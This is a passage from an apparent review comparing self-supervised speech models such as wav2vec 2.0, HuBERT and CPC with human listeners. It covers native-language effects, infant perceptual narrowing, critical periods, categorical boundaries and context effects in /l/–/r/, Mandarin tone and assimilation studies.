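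The objection matters less for the measures of agreement. If people guess equally often on all contrasts, every score moves towards 50% but the order of the contrasts stays the same, and the Spearman correlation depends only on the order. In the regression, a separate term for each listener accounts for differences in how carefully people listened. Lapses add noise, which limits how well any model can predict the answers, but the noise is the same for MFCCs and wav2vec 2.0. Millet and Dunbar also cite an earlier comparison in which the results of a speech experiment on Mechanical Turk closely matched those of the same experiment in a laboratory.

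The choice of layer is a more serious problem. For each model in the 2022 study, Millet and Dunbar used the layer that agreed best with the human data, which was the fifth transformer layer of wav2vec 2.0 and the sixth of HuBERT. The best of twelve layers will look somewhat better than it is, because some of its lead is luck on this set of answers. MFCCs have no layers to choose from, so the comparison favours the self-supervised models. This makes their loss to MFCCs on contrasts more convincing and their good results on single responses a little less so. The vowel study by Millet and colleagues has the same weakness, since it also used the layer that best predicted the discrimination data, again the fifth.

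Later and parallel studies show how to avoid this problem. Bartelds and colleagues chose the layer on a quarter of the accent recordings and reported the correlation on the rest. The tenth layer of the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 performed best, but layers 8 to 11 did not differ significantly from it, so the choice made little difference. *VIPBench* (2026), which compares models with people's judgements of whether two recordings have the same voice, picks the layer on nine tenths of the data and scores it on the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth is held out. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) computes deltas for the 2,214 English triplets from Perceptimatic using HuBERT's ninth layer, chosen beforehand because earlier work had found that it encodes phonemes well.

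Choosing the layer that separates phones best also has a drawback, because that layer is not necessarily the most human-like. *GSLM2* reports that the eleventh layer of the standard HuBERT has the lowest ABX error, while Millet and Dunbar found the closest match to listeners in the sixth layer of the HuBERT they trained themselves.

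## Does a model's training language shape it as a native language shapes a listener?

Millet and Dunbar matched French-trained models with French listeners and English-trained models with English listeners. If the models resemble people, changing a model's training language should also affect it the way a different native language affects a listener. Growing up with French instead of English greatly changes how people hear some sounds and barely changes how they hear others, so a comparison has to look at which sounds are affected as well as how much.

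### What a native language changes

Kuhl and colleagues (2006) tested American and Japanese infants on /r/ and /l/. At 6 to 8 months, the two groups told the sounds apart about equally well. By 10 to 12 months, the American infants had improved and the Japanese infants had got slightly worse. Poli and colleagues point out that the Japanese decline was not statistically significant, although an earlier study did find a significant decline. Because Japanese adults also have trouble with the contrast, Poli and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing a real loss, but they would like to see more infant experiments. The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger than the evidence for the decline.

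Infants' ability to distinguish speech sounds develops differently for different contrasts. They remain able to distinguish some foreign sounds, and they cannot distinguish all speech sounds from the start. For example, some young infants fail to distinguish the first consonants of "sing" and "thing".

Adults' difficulties are just as specific. Hindi has eight consonants where English has only /t/ and /d/. They differ in tongue position (touching the teeth for dental consonants, curled back towards the roof of the mouth for retroflex ones), voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate) and aspiration (whether a puff of air follows). *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities* (Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues, 2024) summarises listening studies in which English speakers learning Hindi have most trouble with tongue position, somewhat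 less with voicing and least with aspiration. If a model's training language shapes it as a native language shapes a listener, a model trained on English should show the same order of difficulty.

### Scoring the difference between two groups

Millet and Dunbar devised a score for this. For each contrast $c$, they subtract the English listeners' accuracy from the French listeners' accuracy. They then take a French-trained and an English-trained version of the same model and subtract their average deltas:

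$$h_c = a_c^{\text{Fr}} - a_c^{\text{En}} \qquad\qquad m_c = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_c^{\text{Fr}}}{s^{\text{Fr}}} - \frac{\bar{\Delta}_c^{\text{En}}}{s^{\text{En}}}$$

Here $a_c$ is the share of trials on the contrast that a group got right, and $\bar{\Delta}_c$ is a model's average delta on those trials. The standard deviation of a model's deltas over all trials, $s$, puts the two models on the same scale, since one may produce larger distances than the other. The native language effect score is the Pearson correlation between $h_c$ and $m_c$ over all contrasts. It is close to 1 if the two models differ most on the contrasts where the two groups of listeners differ most, and in the same direction.

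Two models can each be better at the language they were trained on and still score close to zero. In this invented example, three contrasts are French and three are English. The listeners' columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the models' columns give normalised deltas.

| Contrast | French listeners | English listeners | Difference | French-trained model | English-trained model | Difference |
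|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | 92 | 70 | +22 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| French 2 | 90 | 89 | +1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| French 3 | 85 | 86 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| English 1 | 71 | 91 | −20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| English 2 | 88 | 89 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| English 3 | 84 | 85 | −1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.4 |

On the contrasts of its own language, each group of listeners beats the other by about 7 points on average, and each model beats the other by about 0.23. But the listeners' advantage comes almost entirely from one contrast in each language. French 1 might be the vowels of "rue" and "roue". On those two contrasts, the models do not differ at all. Both difference columns average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the row-by-row products, 0.8, divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

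$$r = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{888 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.04$$

Millet and Dunbar found that a simpler check, whether a French-trained model predicts French listeners better than an English-trained one does, was misleading. Their French-trained HuBERT predicted all the listeners better, including the English ones, while for DeepSpeech, the supervised recogniser, the English-trained model predicted all the listeners better, including the French ones. In each case, one training run had produced a better model than the other. The native language effect score avoids this problem because it never compares how well two models fit the same people.

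The score is noisy because each $h_c$ is a difference between two accuracies, both of which depend on who took part. Even a perfect model would score below 1, so a low score means little unless it is compared with other models' scores on the same contrasts.

### Better at their own language, but on the wrong contrasts

Two papers from 2022 seem to disagree about wav2vec 2.0. In *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) mainly studied brain recordings, but they also ran a behavioural test on French and English recordings from Perceptimatic. It had about 6,000 triplets, covering 524 French and 508 English phone pairs, and 193 listeners from each language. Listeners were better at telling apart sounds from their native language, and wav2vec 2.0 was better at separating sounds from the language it was trained on, whether French or English.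 If the French recordings had simply been easier, both models would have done better on them. Millet and colleagues concluded that 600 hours of unlabelled speech are enough for wav2vec 2.0 to learn language-specific representations.

Millet and Dunbar computed the native language effect score for models of the same kind and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The differences between the French and English versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT hardly predicted the differences between French and English listeners. They describe what these models learn as a "universal" perceptual space. CPC had a small native language effect and did about as well as DeepSpeech over the whole collection. On the vowels the experimenters chose to bring out differences between the two groups, DeepSpeech did far better than every self-supervised model.

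Both results can be true, as in the invented example. The behavioural test in Millet and colleagues averages over phone pairs, and on average the training language helps, whereas the native language effect score depends on which pairs it helps with. The word "universal" is too strong, because a universal space would give neither language an advantage. The two versions of wav2vec 2.0 differ, but not on the phone pairs where French and English listeners differ. The own-language advantage is much less certain for the models (p < 0.05) than for the listeners (p < 10⁻¹⁸), even though both tests cover more than a thousand phone pairs.

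Noise in the score cannot explain the low results of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, since DeepSpeech showed a clear native language effect on the same data. However, DeepSpeech was trained on phoneme labels, which might favor it on a score that averages over phone pairs. Millet and Dunbar checked this by computing the score over single triplets. All the scores dropped sharply, because only a few people had answered each triplet, but DeepSpeech and CPC still scored highest.

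It is less clear why CPC does better than the other two models. It is smaller, it uses only past sound, and it predicts upcoming sound instead of filling in masked stretches. Millet and Dunbar compared models that differ in all three ways, so their comparison cannot show which difference matters.

More recent work on HuBERT also finds an effect of training language. de Seyssel, Chi and Aldeneh (2026), in *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models*, compared a HuBERT trained on one language with one trained on the same total amount of speech split between English and French. The bilingual model made 11.6% errors in phone discrimination and the monolingual one 10.8%. If HuBERT learned only what all languages share, splitting the speech between two languages would not raise the error rate. The researchers then helped the bilingual model distinguish the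 languages, either by adding a classifier that identifies the language or by clustering each language's frames separately to make the training targets. This lowered its error rate to as little as 10.4%. These are again averages over phone pairs, so we cannot tell from them whether the bilingual and monolingual models differ on the contrasts that bilingual and monolingual people perceive differently.

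### Hindi consonants through an English model

A single correlation over hundreds of contrasts also doesn't show where a model goes wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues examined Hindi consonants one dimension at a time. Their English model was the standard wav2vec 2.0, trained on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks. Their Hindi model started from that English model's weights and was trained further on 4,200 hours of Hindi.

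They ran 13 hours of Hindi and 13 hours of English through both models and averaged each layer's output over each phone. They kept at most 67 examples of each phone so that frequent sounds would have no advantage. They then trained a linear probe to identify the phone among 72 in Hindi and 42 in English. The probe was 10 points more accurate on Hindi with the Hindi model than with the English one, and 3 points more accurate on English with the English model.

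The results so far look like a native language advantage. Rodriguez and colleagues then limited the probe to two answers at a time, such as dental or retroflex, while the other features stayed the same, which is closer to what listeners do in an experiment.

| What distinguishes the two Hindi sounds | English speakers learning Hindi | English model compared with Hindi model |
|---|---|---|
| Tongue position (dental or retroflex) | Most difficulty | No gap, both accurate |
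| Voicing | Some difficulty | No gap, both accurate |
| Aspiration | Least difficulty | 25 points less accurate |

The English model falls behind only on aspiration, the distinction that English speakers find easiest. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the overall 10-point gap mainly to these errors. This suggests that wav2vec 2.0 weights the acoustic cues to a consonant differently than a listener does.

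The Hindi model began as an English one, so Rodriguez and colleagues say it may be better to call it bilingual. It also had about four times as much data, which may explain some of its lead on Hindi. These differences make the comparison less clean than one between two monolingual models, but neither explains why the English model did so well on tongue position without any Hindi training.

The probe is a bigger concern because it learned from labelled Hindi examples, which an English listener in a discrimination experiment does not get. Its success shows that the English model keeps enough information to separate dental from retroflex sounds, but the two may not be far apart in the layer. An ABX test, which uses the distances without any training, might have found them hard to tell apart. English listeners may keep some of this information too, since training can improve their perception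 of foreign sounds. The aspiration result is harder to dismiss, because there the English model was far behind even with a trained probe.

### Simulating the first year

The comparisons so far use adults and fully trained models. To study how infants become attuned to a language, researchers test a model at several points during training, using the hours of training speech as a stand-in for age.

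Poli and colleagues describe three theories of how well infants can initially distinguish speech sounds. In the universal theory, newborns can tell all speech sounds apart, then lose the distinctions they do not hear around them. In the attunement theory, newborns have a rough ability that experience sharpens for some contrasts and weakens for others. In the perceptual learning theory, infants start with little ability and learn the distinctions from exposure. A network with random weights corresponds to the perceptual learning theory, whether or not the researchers intended it.

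Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, used a much simpler algorithm than wav2vec 2.0. It describes short slices of sound by their MFCCs and the rates at which these change, then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the slices. It learns from continuous speech without transcripts or phone boundaries. The version trained on Japanese separated English /r/ and /l/ less well than the version trained on English, just as Japanese infants do compared with American infants at 10 to 12 months. However, Poli and colleagues point out that the Japanese version got better at separating /r/ and /l/ with more Japanese training data, while Japanese infants at best stay the same.

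Neural networks show the same pattern on a larger scale. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, reviews simulations in which Lavechin and colleagues trained CPC on 50 to 3,200 hours of audiobooks, in English or French. The largest amount is what a child may hear by age three. The model scored 75% on its native language after 50 hours and over 81% after 3,200. Its score on the foreign language also rose steadily but stayed lower throughout.

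Lavechin and colleagues suggest one reason to interpret this improvement on foreign contrasts cautiously. They averaged over all the contrasts of the foreign language, many of which also exist in the native one, so training on the native language should help with those. Infant researchers mostly test selected contrasts that exist only in the foreign language. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the Japanese version of the clustering model improved on /r/ and /l/, a contrast that Japanese does not have.

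Poli and colleagues trained CPC on up to 500 hours of either Japanese or American English and tested it on /r/ and /l/ as well. For comparison, they used /w/ and /j/ (the first sounds of "wet" and "yet"), which both languages distinguish. They also varied the state from which the training began:

| Starting point | ABX accuracy before any native speech | Japanese-trained model on English /r/–/l/ as training continues |
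|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.3% | Improves |
| 500 hours of animal and environmental sounds | 92.4% | Stays about the same |
| 500 hours of 18 other languages | 93.5% on Japanese, 92.1% on English | Improves |
| Training on American English first | (not comparable) | Declines |

The English-trained model improved on /r/ and /l/ from each of the first three starting points. From random weights, its advantage over the Japanese-trained model also grew with more speech, while the two did about equally well on /w/ and /j/. The models therefore differed on the contrast that separates English from Japanese listeners. Their course of learning matched that of infants best when they had first been trained on animal and environmental sounds, since the Japanese-trained model's flat performance is compatible with the statistically insignificant drop that Kuhl and colleagues measured in Japanese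 infants.

Japanese training seems to bring the network to a certain level on /r/ and /l/, so its accuracy rises if it began below that level and falls if it began above. The multilingual starting model was worse on /r/ and /l/ than the environmental one (85.8% against 87.8% on recordings of conversations), which left it more room to improve. Poli and colleagues found a decline only when they started from a model that had already learned English. They say this may have no direct relevance to evolution. A newborn in Tokyo has not heard hundreds of hours of English, so the decline is more like a child forgetting a first language after moving abroad.

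Pretraining on environmental sounds gave the network a head start, but after 500 hours of speech it was slightly worse overall than the network that began with random weights, and less specialised in its native language. Its error rate was 11.9% lower on the native language than on the foreign one, compared with 16.5% lower for the network without pretraining.

The speech infants hear is also much messier than an audiobook. According to Räsänen, the native advantage was weaker when Lavechin and colleagues trained the model on recordings from microphones that children wore at home. They recovered part of the advantage by giving the model ways to separate speech from other sound and one speaker from another, and by artificially varying the recordings. Other researchers filtered speech to imitate what reaches the womb and trained CPC on it before training it on ordinary speech. The filtered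 speech changed the course of learning but did not improve the overall match with infants. Räsänen adds that these models usually learn best from several passes over the same recordings, while an infant hears each sentence once.

### Starting a second language late

People who start a second language as adults rarely acquire a native accent, and people who stop hearing their first language in early childhood can lose it almost completely. These are called critical period effects. One explanation is that the brain becomes less adaptable as it matures. Another is that learning the first language makes later learning harder, and if so, the effects might appear in a neural network too.

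*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* tests this with HuBERT and recordings of parents talking to young children in English, Japanese and French. The researchers trained the model on a first language for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then on a second for 120,000 steps. If HuBERT learned as people do, starting the second language later would make it worse at telling that language's sounds apart.

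Instead, when English was the second language, accuracy on it generally rose or stayed the same the longer the model had first trained on Japanese or French. But none of these models matched a model trained on English alone, so the earlier training did interfere to some extent. The models also differed from people in how they retained their first language. When English came first, models with longer English training tended to lose more accuracy on English sounds after the switch, while models with only brief English training improved on English as they learned the other language. Including some English in the training after the switch prevented the loss.

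The researchers conclude that critical periods do not follow from statistical learning alone and that innate mechanisms may be needed. However, the second-language result could have another explanation. HuBERT learns to predict cluster labels, and in this study the second-language labels came from the model's own state when it switched languages. A model that had trained for 5,000 steps would produce cruder labels than one that had trained for 120,000, and would then learn from them for the rest of its training. Better labels may therefore explain some of the advantage of a late start. The study also tests only English and averages over two random seeds, the starting values that make training runs differ.

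### Does the training objective cause the decline?

*The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing* (Yoo, 2026) compares two training objectives in a small four-layer network with about 7 million weights. Perceptual narrowing is infants' loss of foreign contrasts. Yoo, an independent researcher, trained the network on speech to children and varied only the objective. In one condition, the network reconstructed hidden frames of the spectrum, and in the other, it picked out the next frame from a set of alternatives, a simplified form of CPC. He tested it on English as the native language and Mandarin as the foreign one. He used ten seeds, which makes it possible to tell small effects from luck.

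After training, the first layer had changed as follows:

| Objective | Change in English ABX accuracy | Change in Mandarin ABX accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct hidden frames | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |
| Pick out the next frame | +1.9 points | +3.5 points |

Under each objective, the Mandarin change had the same direction in all ten seeds. The reconstruction results do look like narrowing, because scores fell by 4.6 points on Mandarin contrasts that English lacks, such as those between tones, but by 1.4 points on contrasts that English shares.

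In a further experiment, Yoo trained the reconstruction network on recordings of people reading Mandarin, and its Mandarin accuracy still fell by 4.7 points. Most of the decline therefore did not happen because Mandarin was foreign, whereas infants who hear Mandarin do not lose the ability to distinguish its sounds. Matching the training language had a real but smaller effect, at 2.2 points. Infants get better at their native language and worse at foreign ones, but no training objective produced this pattern in the network. Yoo tried six further set-ups, including grouping sounds around native prototypes and linking words to their meanings, and in each one accuracy on both languages moved in the same direction. He argues that a single objective acts on a representation that both languages share, so something else would have to mark which contrasts to keep.

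The experiment provides little evidence about wav2vec 2.0 itself. Wav2vec 2.0 is trained to pick out the right dictionary entry among distractors, not to reconstruct the spectrum as Yoo describes, and it hides about half the frames instead of 15%. Yoo's networks were also trained on only 11.1 hours of speech per run, and their first layer scored between 71% and 76%, close to the 73% Yoo obtained from the raw spectrum.

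The decline also disappears in the third and fourth layers. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, followed a full-sized HuBERT through training and found that a probe identified phonemes best from the first layer at the start and from the ninth by the end. A change in the first layer of a briefly trained network may therefore not carry over to the layers that matter in a large one. Yoo replies that both objectives had the same data and network, so size could overturn the comparison only if more training reversed its direction, which nobody has yet tested.

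Yoo repeated the statistics on every possible set of three of his ten seeds. The difference between the objectives on Mandarin was significant in all 120 sets, but in 30% of them the analysis missed that Mandarin overtakes English under next-frame prediction. A study with only a few seeds can easily miss effects of a point or two, which is about the size of most effects in this literature.

### Learning without phoneme categories

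Feldman and colleagues, who argue that infants' hearing could change before they have phoneme categories, separate three effects that researchers often treat as signs of phoneme knowledge:

- People switch abruptly from one label to another along a continuum between two sounds.
- People notice small differences more easily near the boundary between two phonemes.
- People are more sensitive to some acoustic dimensions than to others, as English listeners are to the third formant in /r/ and /l/.

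The evidence for change in the first year mostly concerns the third effect. Few studies have measured how infants label sounds, and they found very gradual boundaries. These boundaries sharpen between the ages of 3 and 7, and sometimes later. If phoneme categories caused the early changes, all three effects should develop together.

A clustering algorithm and CPC both reproduce the Japanese–American difference on /r/ and /l/ without any phoneme labels, so a difference between infants on that contrast does not prove that they have phonemes. These simulations do not show that infants learn this way, and the models that do well on /r/ and /l/ do not lose the contrast as Japanese infants appear to. Part of this mismatch may come from the infant data. Poli and colleagues cite critics who think that laboratory studies overestimate young infants' abilities, because researchers exclude babies who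 cry or stop paying attention and use unusually clear sounds. If young infants are less capable than they seem, their later decline would be smaller, and models that only improve would differ less from them.

The adult data fit a two-stage account, in which children learn a perceptual space first and categories later. DeepSpeech, which was trained with phoneme labels, predicts the differences between French and English adults better than any self-supervised model, as one would expect if adults have categories that the self-supervised models lack. Feldman and colleagues also point out that categories would be easier to learn later, because a child who knows many words can use their meanings to work out which sounds matter.

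But different ways of learning a perceptual space can separate different sounds, so learning one is not enough. wav2vec 2.0 also learns a space without phoneme labels, but it keeps the Hindi distinction that English listeners find hardest and blurs the one they find easiest. To serve as evidence about infants, a learning algorithm would have to match them on particular contrasts, and these models have been tested on very few. Cruz Blandón and colleagues (2023) began to address this with MetaEval, which tests a model on the contrasts from published infant experiments and compares its progress with the combined results of those experiments.

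## Do the models use neighbouring sounds and sound categories as listeners do?

The ABX comparisons measure how far apart two sounds are. Listeners also use the sounds around a phone to decide what it is, so the same stretch of audio can be heard as /l/ after one consonant and as /r/ after another. Psychologists have long measured this effect, and several groups have now run versions of their experiments on wav2vec 2.0.

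### A boundary that moves

Massaro and Cohen (1983), in *Phonological context in speech perception*, synthesised a continuum, a series of seven sounds that change gradually from the start of "lee" to the start of "ree". Only the starting frequency of the third formant differed, from 2,397 Hz at the /l/ end to 1,695 Hz at the /r/ end. In the simplest version of the task, listeners heard the sounds in random order and made a forced choice, pressing either L or R with no button for "something in between". The share of R answers, plotted against the step, typically forms an S-shaped curve that stays low for the first steps, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near the top. The point where it crosses 50% is the boundary between the two sounds.

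Massaro and Cohen put /t/, /s/, /p/ or /v/ in front of each sound. English restricts which sounds can occur together, and linguists call these restrictions phonotactics. A word can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". Both /l/ and /r/ can follow /p/, and neither normally follows /v/. Listeners answered R most often after /t/ and least often after /s/, with /p/ and /v/ in between, although the sounds after the consonant were the same in every case. The boundary moved towards whichever sound English forbids, so listeners needed stronger acoustic evidence to report that sound.

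The consonant might also have changed how the ear responds to the next sound, regardless of the rules of English. To test this, Massaro and Cohen kept the third formant fixed during the consonant for one group and matched it to the following sound for another. The shift was the same in both groups, though each had only three listeners.

The consonant mattered most in the middle of the continuum. Massaro and Cohen's explanation is that listeners multiply two independent sources of evidence:

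$$P(\text{R}) = \frac{T\,C}{T\,C + (1-T)\,D}$$

$T$ is how /r/-like the sound is, from 0 to 1. $C$ and $D$ measure how well the preceding consonant supports /r/ and /l/. Suppose $C$ is 0.8 and $D$ is 0.2 after /t/. An ambiguous sound, with $T$ at 0.5, then gets 80% R answers instead of 50%. For a clear /r/, with $T$ at 0.95, the share of R answers only rises from 95% to 99%.

### Reading a forced choice from a layer

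A pre-trained model has no buttons to press. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, solved this by using the two ends of the continuum as the possible answers. They averaged a layer's vectors over the ambiguous sound X, did the same for the clear /l/ and the clear /r/, and computed

$$\mathrm{sim}(X, R) = 1 - \frac{D_{\cos}(X, R)}{D_{\cos}(X, R) + D_{\cos}(X, L)}$$

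where $D_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance. If X is 0.1 away from the /r/ end and 0.3 away from the /l/ end, the similarity to /r/ is 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that X is equally far from both, so the boundary is where the curve crosses 0.5.

The /l/ end always scores 0 and the /r/ end always scores 1, because each is at distance zero from itself. Any layer that separates the ends at all will therefore produce a curve from 0 to 1, so only the steps in between are informative.

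The similarity measure weights all 768 dimensions equally and uses no labels. The usual alternative, a probe, can give most of its weight to the few dimensions that separate the two sounds, so it can find an effect that the similarity measure misses. But the categories may come from the probe's own training rather than from the speech model.

### How sharp the boundaries are

Categorical perception is the idea that people hear a continuum of speech sounds as two categories with an abrupt change between them and hardly notice differences within a category. In *Sylber*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether speech models do something similar. Sylber is a self-supervised model, built on a relative of HuBERT, that learns to give all the frames of a syllable nearly the same vector. It finds the syllables without labels.

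Cho and colleagues took 52 pairs of rhyming words, such as "ball" and "mall", and made 51 steps between the words in each pair by gradually changing simulated vocal tract movements. They compared each step with both ends and calculated a discriminability index, which estimates how often a choice based on the similarities would be wrong. The index is 0 for a perfectly abrupt change, 0.25 if the similarity changes evenly from one end to the other, and 0.5 for guessing.

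| Representation | Discriminability index |
|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 0.196 |
| MFCCs | 0.188 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 0.174 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 0.143 |
| HuBERT, base | 0.141 |
| HuBERT, large | 0.170 |
| WavLM, large | 0.140 |
| Sylber | 0.112 |

All the self-supervised models have sharper boundaries than the acoustic baselines, although the base version of wav2vec 2.0 is only slightly ahead of MFCCs. A larger network doesn't reliably sharpen the boundaries, since the large wav2vec 2.0 has sharper ones than its base version but the large HuBERT has less sharp ones. These results rank the models but do not measure their agreement with people, because Cho and colleagues did not collect listeners' answers to compare with the curves. They also adjusted the ends of each continuum by hand so that the perceived boundary would fall near the middle.

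Researchers also dispute whether a sharper boundary is more human-like. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, argues that researchers should interpret identification along a continuum differently. A listener may hear every step as slightly different and still have to press L or R, so a steep curve can come from the task. Speech models keep graded information. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, subtracted a model's vector for [t] from its vector for [d] and obtained a direction that corresponds to voicing. Adding this direction to [p] gives approximately [b], and adding more or less of it gives a continuum of voicing. If McMurray is right, this gradual change may be closer to human hearing than the abrupt change in Sylber.

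### English /l/ and /r/ after a consonant

To test whether the boundary moves with the context, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema built an 11-step continuum from "lih" to "rih" and placed /t/, /s/, /v/ or nothing in front of it. They chose this vowel because some of Massaro and Cohen's syllables, such as "tree", are English words and might attract answers for that reason. A speech synthesiser supplied a male and a female voice, but it could not pronounce "tl" or "sr" properly, so the researchers spliced the consonants onto the syllables.

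They first tested a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned to transcribe English, because its output includes probabilities for the letters L and R. With no consonant in front, both the letter probabilities and the similarities in the last layer crossed over from /l/ to /r/ at step 5. The crossover came at step 4 after /t/ and at step 6 after /s/. The shift was generally largest for the most ambiguous sounds, as it is for human listeners.

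The bias was absent in the first transformer layer and appeared around the fourth. The model that was only pre-trained, without transcripts, showed a weaker form of the same bias from the fourth or fifth layer. Neither an untrained network nor a wav2vec 2.0 model pre-trained on recordings without speech showed a clear bias. So the bias comes from training on English speech, and training to output letters strengthens it.

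The evidence is limited in places. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema used only two synthetic voices and one pair of phones, and they describe their experiments as exploratory. They summarised each layer by the largest difference between the /t/ and /s/ continua, but the noisy measurements of the control models also had such peaks. The full layer-by-layer curves support the conclusion better than the peaks.

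The experiment also leaves open what the model has learned. People might shift the boundary because they know a rule against "tl" or because they have heard many words with "tr" and none with "tl". Moreton, in *Evidence for Phonological Grammar in Speech Perception*, separated these explanations using another restriction. English words can end in the vowel of "see" but not in the vowel of "sit". Final "gree" occurs 453 times per million words and final "kree" only 10 times, so a listener who relies on frequency should shift the boundary more after "gr". Moreton's 14 listeners shifted it equally after both. A model trained to fill in hidden speech learns from what tends to occur together, and might well be more sensitive to frequency than these listeners were. The /l/–/r/ test cannot show whether it is, because the sequences that English forbids also hardly ever occur.

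### Mandarin tones

*Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) tested a different use of context, and the pre-trained model failed.

Mandarin distinguishes words by pitch. Tone 3 is low and falling, sometimes with a rise at the end, and Tone 4 falls from high to low. Because the voice takes time to change pitch, a Tone 3 that follows a syllable ending high starts higher than usual and sounds more like Tone 4. Listeners compensate for this overlap between neighbouring sounds, which is called coarticulation. Zhang, Ding and Lee found in *The influence of preceding speech and nonspeech contexts on Mandarin tone identification* that people were more likely to hear an ambiguous syllable as Tone 3 after Tones 1 and 2, which end high, than after Tone 4, which ends low. Their answers for syllables played alone fell in between, so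 listeners start from a neutral boundary between Tones 3 and 4 and shift it in either direction depending on the preceding tone.

Kirby and colleagues imitated this experiment at a much larger scale. They took recordings from 40 Mandarin speakers and changed only the pitch of the second syllable, in 14 steps from Tone 4 to Tone 3. They did this with the syllable after each of the three context tones and by itself, which gave about 13,700 continua, or 192,000 sounds. They ran these through two versions of wav2vec 2.0, one pre-trained on 1,000 hours of untranscribed Mandarin and the other fine-tuned on 178 hours with transcripts.

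With the similarity measure, the pre-trained model showed no compensation in any layer. Adding a preceding syllable changed the curves slightly, but its tone made no difference. In the later layers of the fine-tuned model, ambiguous syllables moved towards Tone 3 after Tone 1, as they do for listeners. But the shifts were small, and the curves after Tone 2 resembled those after Tone 4, whereas listeners treat Tone 2 like Tone 1.

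Kirby and colleagues found more with probes, which they trained on natural Tone 3 and Tone 4 syllables from other recordings. Accuracy rose from 82% on the convolutional encoder's output to as much as 99% in the higher transformer layers. When tested on the continua, the probes showed some compensation in both models, and the eighth layer of the fine-tuned model came closest to listeners. For syllables played alone, people give an ordinary S-shaped curve, but no layer of either model produced one. In the fine-tuned model, the probes classified most of these syllables as Tone 4 regardless of pitch.

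The probes may explain part of this failure. They learned from syllables in whole sentences, whose vectors contained a lot of context, but then had to classify syllables that the network had received in isolation. Kirby and colleagues also point out that Tone 4 is the most frequent tone in Mandarin, which might explain the bias, and that the test syllables lacked the rise with which speakers often end Tone 3 before a pause. None of this affects the similarity measure, which used no probe and had found no compensation in the pre-trained model.

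### Why one test succeeded and the other failed

Kirby and colleagues suggest that pitch is harder to interpret than the difference between /l/ and /r/. Pitch reflects the word's tone and the tones around it, but also the speaker's range, the melody of the sentence and the consonants in the syllable, so a preceding high tone is only one possible explanation for a high starting pitch. The researchers also think that labels matter, since both fine-tuning and probe training supply tone categories.

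The two experiments also depend on different kinds of knowledge. English does not allow "tl", so a network that has learned which sounds tend to follow /t/ could use that alone to move an ambiguous sound towards /r/. Both Tone 3 and Tone 4 can follow Tone 1, so knowing the likely sequences helps much less. The network would have to recognise that the previous syllable had raised the pitch and discount the rise. Its training may even discourage this, because wav2vec 2.0 has to identify the hidden sound as it was spoken, including the raised pitch.

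A network can contain information about neighbouring sounds without using it as listeners do. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in single frames of large wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM models. To find how a layer represents "the previous phone is voiced", they averaged the frames for which this was true and subtracted the average of the frames for which it was false. They did the same for the current and next phones. The resulting directions were nearly at right angles, so a frame can encode the voicing of the previous phone separately from that of the current phone. The information also changed at phone boundaries, although the models were never given these boundaries.

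This arrangement may help explain the Mandarin result. If a layer stores the previous tone in separate directions from the current syllable, the previous tone can be easy to decode without changing how close the current syllable is to Tone 3. For a listener who compensates, the previous tone changes which tone the current syllable is heard as.

### "Clea[m] pan"

Neighbouring sounds can also turn one phoneme into another. In fast speech, the n of "clean pan" often becomes an m because the lips are already closing for the p, a change called place assimilation. People usually still hear "clean", and they do so more readily when the next sound could have caused the change. The s in "clea[m] spoon" could not have caused it, because English speakers don't close their lips for an s.

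In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) played such sentences to a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for English transcription and counted how often it wrote the intended consonant. They took 48 sentences of each kind from an earlier experiment with 26 American listeners. Like people, the model restored the consonant more often when the next sound could have caused the change, but it also restored it in 40% of the cases where the next sound could not. It always wrote "clean spoon" for "clea[m] spoon", although the [s] could not have caused the change, and always wrote "tam belt" for "ta[m] belt", where the [b] could have.

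Knowledge of words explains part of this, since "cleam" is not a word and "clean" is. When the changed form was itself a word, as in "a quick ru[m] picks you up", the model mostly wrote what the speaker had pronounced. Human listeners can then use the meaning of the previous sentence, so after "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity" they also consider "run" if the next sound allows it. The model did not use that sentence. It gave the intended consonant an average probability of 0.14 with the helpful sentence and 0.17 without it. Whisper, whose decoder predicts each word from the preceding ones, restored consonants more often overall but was no more sensitive to the earlier sentence.

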